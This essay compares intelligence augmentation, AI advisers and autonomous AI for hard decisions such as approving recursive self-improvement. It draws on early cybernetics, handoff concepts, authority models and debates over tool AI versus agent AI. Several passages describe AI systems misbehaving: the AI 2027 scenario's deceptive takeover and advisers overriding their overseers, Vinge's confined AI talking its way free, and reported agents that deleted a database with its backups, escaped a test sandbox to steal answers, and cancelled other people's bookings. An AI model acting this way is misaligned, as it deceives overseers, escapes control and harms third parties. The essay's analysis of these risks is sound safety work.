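# Intelligence augmentation as an alternative to autonomous AI for hard decisions

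## What makes a decision hard, and three ways to have it made

Intelligence augmentation means making human decision-makers more capable, either by changing them or by giving them better tools. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Some of its current supporters offer it as an alternative to autonomous AI, which makes and carries out decisions without a human approving each one. The disagreement over which to use matters most for a small class of decisions that are so large, unfamiliar and hard to reverse that people doubt whether humans as they are can make them well.

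For example, suppose a company asks its government for permission to start an AI system that will design its own successors. Those successors will design further ones, while the company's engineers mostly watch. Ministers have a few weeks to answer. This process is called recursive self-improvement. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines it as an AI system proposing, implementing, evaluating and integrating changes to itself or its successor without human involvement.

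### Why the ministers' choice is hard

A hard decision is a choice with very high stakes, little or no chance to learn from a first failure, weak feedback and, often, disputed values. The successor application has all four features.

The stakes come from the possibility that a chain of AI systems, each designing a better successor, could lead to superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Designing AI is itself a cognitive task, so a system slightly better at it than people could produce a successor that is better still. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says such systems could bring enormous good in science and healthcare but might also increase the risk of humans losing control.

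Which of these the country gets depends largely on alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues what the people it serves intend. Alignment is separate from ability, and a very able system with the wrong goals is worse than a clumsy one because it achieves more of what it pursues. Alignment is also difficult to establish, because developers train a model by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well rather than by writing down its goals, and several different goals can produce the same good behaviour in every test they run. The difficulty returns with each generation of successors. Anthropic describes one future in which the rare misalignments of today's models compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. In another, the models are aligned and capable enough to find solutions that humans have missed, or wise enough to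 stop if they cannot.

Most technologies let people fail first and learn afterwards. The alchemists fooled themselves about turning lead into gold, and humanity survived their mistakes. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts their case with superintelligence, where one serious error could leave nobody to correct it. People can disagree about how literally to take "one attempt". If misalignment grows over several generations, a government could still have time to stop the run, provided that somebody notices the problem.

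Feedback is weak when the people deciding cannot tell whether they chose well soon enough for it to matter. A central bank that sets interest rates badly will usually see the result in prices within a few years. But ministers who approved the successor system might see better products and higher test scores for a while even if they chose badly. *Why would making humans smarter help?* says that nobody has a source of ground truth for checking whether an AI-generated alignment proposal is safe. Anthropic makes a weaker claim, conceding that people may fail to build the tools that would show which path they are on.

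The applicant also holds some of the evidence. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in November 2026. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help other companies. A government could presumably demand to see such material, but outside critics of its decision could not. The subject of the decision is also hard to define, because companies use AI to develop AI every day. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses the problem of distinguishing that routine work from recursive self-improvement.

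Even if the ministers knew the odds exactly, they would still have to weigh, say, a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe against cures that arrive ten years sooner. A person who is ill today may weigh these differently from a healthy person with small children. Koon (2025) observes in *A Beautiful Mind*, a paper on AI tools for human reasoning, that decisions often have several contradictory objectives, and that resolving them takes human deliberation or creativity. The public debate about AI already shows such disagreement. In September 2026 heads of state issued a joint call for control of frontier AI models. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, replied in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). Anthropic thinks that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but fears one that merely lets the least cautious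 developers catch up. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as who would catch up and how fast, and partly about how much danger is worth accepting and for whose benefit.

Time pressure is a fifth feature, and it makes the other four worse. Nobody can run a long trial in a few weeks, so the feedback gets even weaker. There is also little time to split the approval into small reversible steps or to hold a proper public debate. But waiting is risky too, because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

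Governments already act on AI at this speed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled all access to them late on a Friday night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). The department's decision was fast, but it was much easier than the one the ministers face because officials can lift an export control.

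### How near the question is

In March 2024 the best Claude model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later it could complete tasks that take 12 hours, and Anthropic estimates that this length has recently doubled about every four months. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Ginns and colleagues reported in December that AI now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, and that agent workdays per researcher at OpenAI rose elevenfold in five months. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have climbed at about twice their historical rate since October 2025. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

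People still mostly choose what to work on, and an experiment at Anthropic bears on how long that will last. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It preferred the idea from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. These figures overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because the staff had picked moments when the human did poorly. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. So in spring 2026 models still lacked some of the research judgement that a fully self-improving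 system would need, though they were improving quickly.

### Three routes

There are three broad answers to the doubt about unaided human deciders.

The first is enhanced humans, people whose own cognitive ability has risen through genetic, neural or other biological means. The government would refuse or postpone the application until such people existed, then give them the years they needed to work out whether anyone could build the system safely, and how.

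The second way is to use AI advisers, which provide information or recommendations while a human keeps the formal power to decide. They would examine the company's evidence, look for flaws in its safety case and forecast the consequences of each answer. The ministers would then vote.

The third way is autonomous AI. The government would set the goals and limits in advance and give an AI system the authority to grant, refuse or withdraw the permit on its own.

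Intelligence augmentation covers the first two, which differ greatly in how soon ministers could use them. *Why would making humans smarter help?* favours enhancement but acknowledges that it cannot outpace AI development. The plan requires AI companies to stop first, because many enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work. AI advisers are available this week, but an adviser is itself an AI system whose alignment somebody has to trust, and a minister with no time to check its advice may be deciding in name only. Autonomous AI makes the problem more circular, since the government would rely on one system's alignment to judge whether another's is good enough.

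### From Ashby to Vinge

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, began from a worry about social and economic problems: "We have built a civilization beyond our understanding". People's first instinct, he wrote, is to look for a Napoleon or an Archimedes. But intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. He compared the hope for greater minds to a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves for heavy engineering. What changed physical work was Watt's turn to power outside the body. A workman of the 1950s could command a thousand horsepower with muscles that supply about a tenth of one, and Ashby reckoned that an amplifier of the same ratio would give a thinker an IQ of a million. (IQ is not really the kind of scale that one can multiply, but the ambition is clear.)

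Ashby's design rests on the claim that solving a problem means selecting. Any random process will eventually produce the right answer among wrong ones, so the task is to discard the wrong ones, and a person can delegate most of that. In his example, a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit selection when he chooses Green. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Similarly, people could specify a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family, and leave a machine to find an arrangement that meets those conditions.

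In this scheme, humans still set the goals and the machine does the searching. Ashby's machine is connected to the real economy and searches by trial and error, rejecting one state of the economy after another until the conditions hold. Ministers who get only one attempt at a hard decision cannot use this method unless they have a model of the world good enough to run the trials in.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) called for a closer partnership between people and computers. In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He acknowledged that he was the only subject. From this record he drew a division of labour in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers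 do the routine work that prepares a decision. People would also handle very improbable situations for which the computer had no routine, a category that describes most hard decisions fairly well.

Licklider wanted the partnership between people and computers partly for speed. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and gets an answer next week, long after the battle is over. He expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually. He guessed that there would be 15 years of productive symbiosis before then, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

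Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) set out the programme most fully in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and derive solutions. He argued that it was needed because the complexity and urgency of human problems were growing faster than the means of handling them. He sorted those means into artifacts, language, methodology and training, so a computer was only one part of the system. He disagreed with Ashby about what limits people. He thought a given person's effectiveness was unlikely to be "intelligence limited", and that tools and methods could improve a great deal before the brain became the obstacle. Supporters of enhanced humans have to reject this view, at least for problems that allow one attempt. Engelbart's research strategy was also a self-improving loop, but one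 that included a human. It took the quickest gains first and used them to obtain the next, starting with better tools for programmers.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) removed the human from the decision. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This is the original form of the successor application. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Meeting that condition is the whole alignment problem, and he did not say how to do it.

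Good opens his essay by declaring that human survival depends on building the ultraintelligent machine early. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He allowed that this value could be positive or negative. Until the machine arrived, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working closely together, much as Licklider did.

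In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed several ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers alone, large networks together with their users, very close links between person and machine, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the approach that builds on people intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely easier than building superhuman intelligence from computers alone, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He doubted that a government could block the computer-only approach, arguing that the advantages of automation are so great that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He also doubted that such a machine could be confined, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would in time come up with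 "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer, but reported that he had not. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved through deadly competition, so a creature built from scratch might even be more benign. Vinge was sure only that people should consider amplification, because it might give them more options.

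## When advice becomes the decision

Ministers who take advice from an AI system keep the formal power to decide, but they can differ in how much of the deciding they do themselves. One minister might study the company's evidence for a fortnight, reach a view and then ask the system to look for flaws in it. Another might ask for a recommendation and sign it within a few hours, having done little of the deciding.

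### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes two kinds of handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). A trust handoff has happened when AI systems could seriously harm the people relying on them if they chose to. A decision handoff has happened when AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a human still signs off on them.

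People can hand over trust and decisions to an AI in small ways. A programmer who lets Claude write most of a codebase is giving it some trust, because it could have planted security holes that the programmer would never notice. The programmer also hands over decisions by giving the model only a high-level goal, then pressing tab to accept each suggestion unless a two-second look shows it's crazy.

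*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes two large-scale cases of advice becoming the decision. In September 2027, thousands of copies of an AI system called Agent-4 help secure the network they run on, advise the company's leaders and design their successor. Agent-4 appears loyal, but if it isn't, it and its descendants could plausibly end up controlling the world. In one of the story's two endings, set in July 2028, a human Oversight Committee formally commands another system, Safer-4, which negotiates and carries out a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The committee raises no objection. Whenever members objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree.

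Kokotajlo compares this to a child king who trusts a grand vizier to run the kingdom. The king still has the legal power to overrule the vizier, but an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or ban a new religion should study the vizier's thinking and mostly ignore the king's.

People can hand over trust to AI systems long before they hand over decisions. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the AI systems take over, the point of no return comes around September 2027. Politicians and chief executives keep arguing and issuing orders for months afterwards, and the systems obey as part of their deception. Ministers could likewise hand over trust on the day they approve the successor application, even if they still make every later decision. It is harder to imagine handing over decisions first, because AI systems would have to make all the important decisions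 while being watched so closely that they could not seize power if they tried.

A trustworthy adviser is also not necessarily a good decision-maker. Kokotajlo compares this to a non-profit's board choosing a chief executive. One candidate would never lie to the board and would leave when told to, but is more willing to take risks than the board is. The board could trust this candidate completely and still be right not to hire them.

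A reader who commented on the post objected that both notions are too vague to date or test. Kokotajlo lists AI systems from different companies monitoring each other as a mild form of trust handoff, but also speaks of such monitoring as a way to avoid trust handoff. Employees acting together could already destroy almost any company, yet nobody says that shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. The reader feared that people would defend the weak claim that an automated economy could in principle turn on its owners, then act as if they had shown that a very risky handoff was inevitable. The reader thought it would be better to ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks are and how far power is concentrated in a single AI system.

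Kokotajlo accepted much of this and asked for better terms, but denied that the concepts were unfalsifiable. The objection seems much stronger against trust handoff, because whether AI systems "could" harm people depends on how many one imagines colluding. Decision handoff could at least be tested by the outsider's prediction.

### Classifying the machine

An older approach classifies how people and machines divide work by what the machine may do. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out a ten-level scale of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the human works without help. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one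 at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 the computer acts without waiting for the human. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, reports only if it decides to at level 9 and ignores the human altogether at level 10.

AI advisers are at levels 2 to 5. Autonomous AI starts at level 6, where the system acts unless a person objects. This is a useful line for a law to draw, but it doesn't distinguish between the two ministers above, who are both at level 4.

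The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies much more capable machines in a similar way, as summarised in *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for an online reading group. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly to pursue long-range objectives. A tool is software that does not behave like an agent with goals. Bostrom sees little difference between a genie and a sovereign, and thinks each type could more or less imitate the others. An oracle whose owner builds every blueprint it supplies will change the world about as much as a genie.

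Genies and sovereigns could also describe what they are about to do and wait for approval. According to the reading guide, this preview might not help much, because the AI system can't describe the whole future in a short conversation and has to choose which details to mention. If it is wrong about what people value and has not identified its mistakes, it has no way to pick out the detail that would have made them refuse.

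### Formal and real authority

Economists noticed the same gap inside companies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) choose among projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. A principal who knows picks her own favourite. One who does not know accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly might be much worse. Her expected payoff is

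EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her own investigation,

where B is the value to her of her favourite project and α is the fraction of it that she can expect from the agent's favourite. The agent has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. If a minister gets to the bottom of 10% of cases and her adviser of 90%, the adviser settles 81% of them. The minister settles 10%, and in the other 9% neither knows enough to propose anything.

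So rubber-stamping can be a sensible response to ignorance, and telling ministers to be more diligent will not help much if they have no time. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss loses real authority when she has too many subordinates or is in a hurry. When delay does harm, she spends less time checking a project the sooner it will become obsolete, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves it without checking at all. An agent with a self-serving proposal may gain by submitting it late, although lateness might also make her suspicious. This suggests that a few weeks is too short a deadline for the successor application, even with an excellent adviser.

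In the model, bosses gain something from being overloaded, because subordinates who expect to get their way work harder at finding good projects. This part carries over less well to AI advisers, which presumably do not need that encouragement.

### Counting the overrides

The example of the child king suggests a practical test, which is to ask whose reasoning an outsider must know to predict the outcome. Aghion and Tirole mention a related measure of real authority, which is how often bosses overrule their subordinates.

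Suppose a minister decides 1,000 yes-or-no permit applications, with an AI recommendation on each. If she overrules 20 recommendations, an outsider who knows only what the AI recommended can predict 980 outcomes correctly. If she overrules 300, the outsider gets 700 right, compared with about 500 by tossing a coin. She seems to be a figurehead in the first case, but in the second she seems to be making the decisions herself.

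However, the first minister might simply agree with her adviser. To find out, the ministry could have her write down her own answer before she sees the advice. The table gives three possible results, assuming she never overrules a recommendation that matches her own answer.

| Minister | Cases where her first answer differs from the advice | Cases where she overrules | Outcomes the advice predicts | Outcomes her first answer predicts |
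|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 200 | 20 | 980 | 820 |
| Like-minded | 20 | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Independent | 320 | 300 | 700 | 980 |

The deferential and like-minded ministers overrode the adviser the same number of times, but the deferential minister gave way in 180 of 200 disagreements and the like-minded one never did. Only the deferential minister has handed over her decisions. She may have been right to do so if the adviser's reasons were good, and experiments on when people should override a machine are relevant to that question.

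In the economists' model, very different levels of scrutiny can produce the same override rate. In the simplest case, α is also the chance that both parties prefer the same project. The principal overrules a proposal only if she is informed, which has probability E, and disagrees, so the override rate is E(1 − α). A minister who investigates every proposal and shares her adviser's preference 98% of the time overrules 2% of proposals. A minister who investigates 4% of proposals and shares her adviser's preference half the time also overrules 2%, but out of 1,000 proposals she approves about 480 that she would have rejected if she had investigated them.

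People may also have strong control even when they rarely override an adviser. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates censor themselves when they know a proposal will fail. An adviser trained on a strict minister's past refusals might stop recommending what she refuses. Her overrides would then drop from 300 to 20, though her preferences still shaped every case.

It also matters which 20 cases she overruled. A superior may deliberately leave small matters alone and intervene only in large ones, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping. A king who leaves taxes to his vizier but decides on every war himself has kept a lot of power. Hard decisions are rare, which makes it difficult to tell from past cases who really controls them. A government might face two or three successor applications in a decade, and its record on 1,000 ordinary permits is weak evidence of how it would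 handle them.

### Who chose the options and the facts

Suppose the adviser gives ministers three options for the successor system: approve it, approve it with monitoring, or refuse it for five years. It recommends monitoring, but after a fierce debate the ministers refuse. They are recorded as overriding the adviser, and an outsider who relied on the recommendation would have predicted the wrong result. But the adviser had left out a fourth option, approving one generation of successors and voting again before the next, which most of the ministers would have preferred. The outsider could have predicted that this option would lose only by knowing how the adviser drew up its list.

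The same problem arises when an AI supplies the facts. Another reader of Kokotajlo's post proposed the term "epistemic handoff" for a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on briefings and analyses from Agent-4. The reader thought this starts to look like "decision handoff in disguise". Parasuraman and colleagues' model can describe this case because it treats gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting as separate functions, each with its own level of automation. The president has automated the gathering and analysis almost completely but not the choosing, so counting how often he overrides the AI would make him look very independent.

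In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent also decides which of his findings to report. He may prefer his boss to be uninformed, because then she lets him have his way. When their aims differ enough, he withholds information that would make her own investigation easier.

A boss who knows little can still protect herself if the agent's information is what Aghion and Tirole call hard, meaning that she can verify it immediately, with no effort or expense. She can refuse to sign until he shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. If the information is soft, she cannot verify it, and his report is only a suggestion. Ministers could demand hard evidence for a claim about how much electricity the successor system will use. This would help them much less with a claim that the system is aligned, because nobody yet has a dependable way to check that. Ministers who insisted on hard evidence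 of alignment would have to refuse every application for now, which some people would consider the correct result.

A ministry could get some idea of how much it relies on an adviser to understand a situation by giving the same file to a second adviser from another company. If ministers vote differently depending on which briefing they read, the briefings are determining much of the decision. This check would miss a blind spot that both advisers share.

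### Can AI stay a tool?

All of this might matter less if engineers could build AI that stays an adviser by design. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that they could. He was criticising a research group that wanted to give a superintelligent AI the right goals and let it act. He thought such a plan would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, even if 100 of the best available people had checked the argument for its safety.

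Karnofsky's alternative to an agent was "tool AI", such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best. The driver can follow that route or change the settings. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then explains the calculation to the user. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. In nearly all software the calculation is a separate step, so programmers can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, since neither the calculation nor the explanation includes an instruction to maximise anything in the world.

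Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered for the research group that explaining a recommendation is far from simple. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible sequences. After the user has taken a dozen such answers on faith, the designers will want to require plans the user can understand. That requires a program that models the user's mind and selects explanations by their effect on it, which is very different from displaying a map. Yudkowsky also disputed that advice is the natural form of software, since computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without the user's approval.

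Karnofsky himself expected people to relax some controls. He suggested that a tool might at first need approval for each proposal to collect more data, and that programmers could remove particular steps of human review once it was clear that they worked as intended. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described routinely writing a program to answer a question, waiting until it answered reliably, and then letting it act with as little human input as possible. This is reasonable for servers, where people can see and repair mistakes. A ministry would be tempted to do the same after a long run of good advice on ordinary permits, although that record is weak evidence of how good the advice would be in an unprecedented case.

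In 2016 the essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would push everyone to let AI act without human review. As AI speeds up its part of a job, the human part takes up a larger share of the time. Suppose a task takes ten hours, one of which is human review. Removing the review makes the task about 11% faster, which is hardly worth the risk. If AI then cuts the other nine hours to nine minutes, review takes up 87% of the total time, and removing it makes the task more than seven times faster. The incentive to remove the reviewer is much stronger, even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

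Gwern uses "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, to show how the human share of decisions shrinks. At first grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people limited themselves to preparing openings. Gwern adds that users check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. Even Google Maps has effects that no driver approved, because thousands of people following its directions change the traffic those directions depend on.

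An AI system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think should also learn more than one that takes its data as given. An agent can always refrain from acting, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. *Tools want to become agents* describes another path from tool to agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the tool, so the best plan may well be to use it as an agent.

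Karnofsky had anticipated the competitive argument. He replied that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would also ignore theories of safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. That answers the research group he was criticising, but it implies that tool AI is unstable without enforcement.

Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, look for a stable middle ground between AI that only advises and full autonomy. They agree that once an AI system has better strategic judgement than humans, not having to wait for them gives it a speed advantage. They propose delegates that can make and carry out decisions on request, under continuous human monitoring, but have no lasting goals outside the task. A delegate would not do useful things unasked or stop its user from making a series of bad choices. Tallinn and Ngo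 accept these drawbacks because a clear boundary could prevent a gradual slide into full autonomy.

### The agents of 2026

Gwern's forecast about demand has held up well. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page from the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI on code and agent workdays show how far this has gone inside those companies. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe some of the results. In April, an agent on a routine task ran into a problem and, while trying to fix it, deleted a company's database and all the backups. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment during a hacking test and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers. Another agent got its user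 into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Like the genies in old stories, these agents completed their tasks in ways that caused harm.

The forecast about learning has a more mixed record. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting a fixed body of text, which is close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool. But Gwern later noted that GPT-3, trained only this way, could imitate agents well. Karnofsky was largely right that calculation and execution are separable, and the same model can advise one customer and act for another. That also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, since the customer mainly has to connect the model to something it can operate.

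Most of this evidence comes from software and commerce, where errors usually do little harm and faster competitors win business. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of very bad outcomes may slow the change, and both apply strongly to hard decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, principals delegate formal authority mainly when the matter is less important to them or they trust the agent. Ministers will therefore probably keep signing the largest decisions long after they have automated routine permits. Their real authority is less secure, because AI agents elsewhere in the economy produce more applications, longer technical files and shorter deadlines. Under these conditions, an uninformed boss approves what she is given. So for hard decisions, an epistemic handoff, in which people keep formal authority but rely on AI's judgment, looks more likely than an open transfer of power.

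Kokotajlo tentatively expects most leaders of AI programmes to trust AI systems too early and hand over decisions to them too late. There could be a period in which AI systems control their own data centres and could take over if they tried, while humans still insist on approving each decision, which mostly slows things down.

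## Whether more intelligent people would decide better

Enhanced humans would have less reason to hand over trust or decisions to an AI system, because they might understand something like the successor application well enough to settle it themselves. The argument for creating them has three premises:

1. Some of the problems behind hard decisions, above all alignment, are too difficult for today's best minds.
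2. Much more intelligent people would be considerably better at solving them.
3. The extra intelligence would do more to remove dangers than to create them.

The argument depends on the last premise because people who could work out how to align a superintelligence could presumably also work out how to build one sooner.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) defends it at length in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. HIA is human intelligence amplification, which Benson-Tilsen works on, and X-risk is existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists every reason Benson-Tilsen could think of why amplification might increase the danger from AI, including some that the author does not believe.

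These essays use "intelligence" to mean any ability to solve problems by thinking, including good judgement. In practice it means IQ, because an ability is hard to raise if nobody can measure it. IQ tests set the average at 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Benson-Tilsen envisions gains of 30 to 50 points, enough to make an average person a genius.

### Why intelligence might help

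Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is unsolvable, but *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that people are not yet capable enough for their belief that they have a solution to be good evidence that they do. It points out that AI researchers keep hoping to have AI do the alignment research, which suggests that they doubt their own ability to do it. This is fairly weak evidence, since researchers might also want help because the work is slow or because they expect to run out of time. A young field could also look much the same whether its problem is solvable or out of reach.

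Yudkowsky and Soares expect greater intelligence to bring mainly better self-knowledge. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks could show the effect. Most scientists hold on to a favourite theory until experiments force them to drop it, and some never do. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would no longer be systematically overconfident, even in unfamiliar fields. If they expected a plan to work, it generally would. A government could then act on their word without waiting for feedback, as it must when a decision allows only one attempt.

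Benson-Tilsen thinks the gains would go to safety mainly because good outcomes are narrow targets. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how, and what to do afterwards. Similarly, it takes less understanding to build an AI system that wreaks havoc than one that benefits people. Somebody who only wants to build powerful AI can also fail a hundred times and learn from each failure, while somebody who wants the first superintelligence to be safe may get one try. More good theory should therefore help safety more, because safety work can't rely on trial and error instead.

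Enhanced people might also change what others are willing to do. An AI researcher can dismiss warnings by telling himself that the critics don't understand the technology. That would be harder if there were many people plainly cleverer than him and better informed about AI, and nearly all of them said that nobody should build it. Some leaders of AI projects might come to see the danger for themselves. People recoil from a needle that has just been in an HIV patient's arm, even though they can't see the virus, because they understand infection well enough to find the threat concrete. Benson-Tilsen accepts that very clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more vivid. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would also be less reason to risk building AI for the same cures.

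The effect on opinion depends on what the enhanced people conclude. Benson-Tilsen assumes that any general AI built before someone solves alignment would kill everyone, and expects people with better minds to see this. If they decided that the danger was small, their prestige would speed up AI development. Someone who trusts their judgement should welcome that too, but then their influence on opinion can't count as a separate reason to expect caution.

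### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also argues that raising intelligence would probably reduce existential risk, because lowering it would not, and it is not very plausible that the present level happens to be the best one.

This adapts a test from Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) for detecting status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one. One of their examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The survey offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose what the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose what they already had and 5.8% chose what the other group had.

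Some people think that raising human intelligence would do more harm than good, even by a medically safe method. The test is to ask them whether lowering it would do good. Most say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is a local optimum, where a small move in either direction makes things worse. But a quantity that can take a wide range of values usually has few such points. It would be a surprising coincidence if humanity were at one, so the objectors have to explain why it is. If no good explanation is available, Bostrom and Ord suspect that the objection came from status quo bias.

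One possible reason to keep human intelligence at its current level is that evolution has already optimized it. Evolution has probably tuned the size of the heart quite well, but it shaped the brain for a life without reading or abstract work, when a larger brain was hard to feed and dangerous to give birth to. Another possible reason is the work of adapting, such as rewriting school curricula, but societies would do that once and keep the benefits. A third is the risk of unforeseen harm, to which Bostrom and Ord reply that there may also be unforeseen benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, without being able to foresee literature or music.

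They offer a second version of the test, in which a poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy can raise everyone's intelligence by just enough to compensate, and people would surely use it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had used the therapy with no poison in the water, so using it in that case should be acceptable too.

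The test does not support every change. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might be pointless, since clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people's present heights. They also concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. Gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, or two to three standard deviations, seem large enough for this to matter.

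Another weakness of Benson-Tilsen's version is that it concerns existential risk from AI, whereas Bostrom and Ord consider consequences overall. A humanity that was 30 points less intelligent would be poorer and sicker, but it might also be unable to build dangerous AI. An objector can therefore say that lower intelligence would have been safer in this respect without wanting to lower anyone's. A small rise in intelligence could increase this danger even if the present level is not optimal.

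Intelligence is also only one dimension of a person or a society. If a car's engine suits its brakes, a weaker engine would make the car slow and a stronger one would make it dangerous. But the engine is optimal only for those brakes, and the best improvement would be to strengthen both. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives a reason why human intelligence could be matched to society's restraints in a similar way without any coincidence. Societies have adapted their ways of restraining dangerous technology to people as they are, and a fast rise in ability could leave those restraints behind. However, governments are already struggling to control AI, so the match does not seem very close. Enhanced people could also work on improving the restraints.

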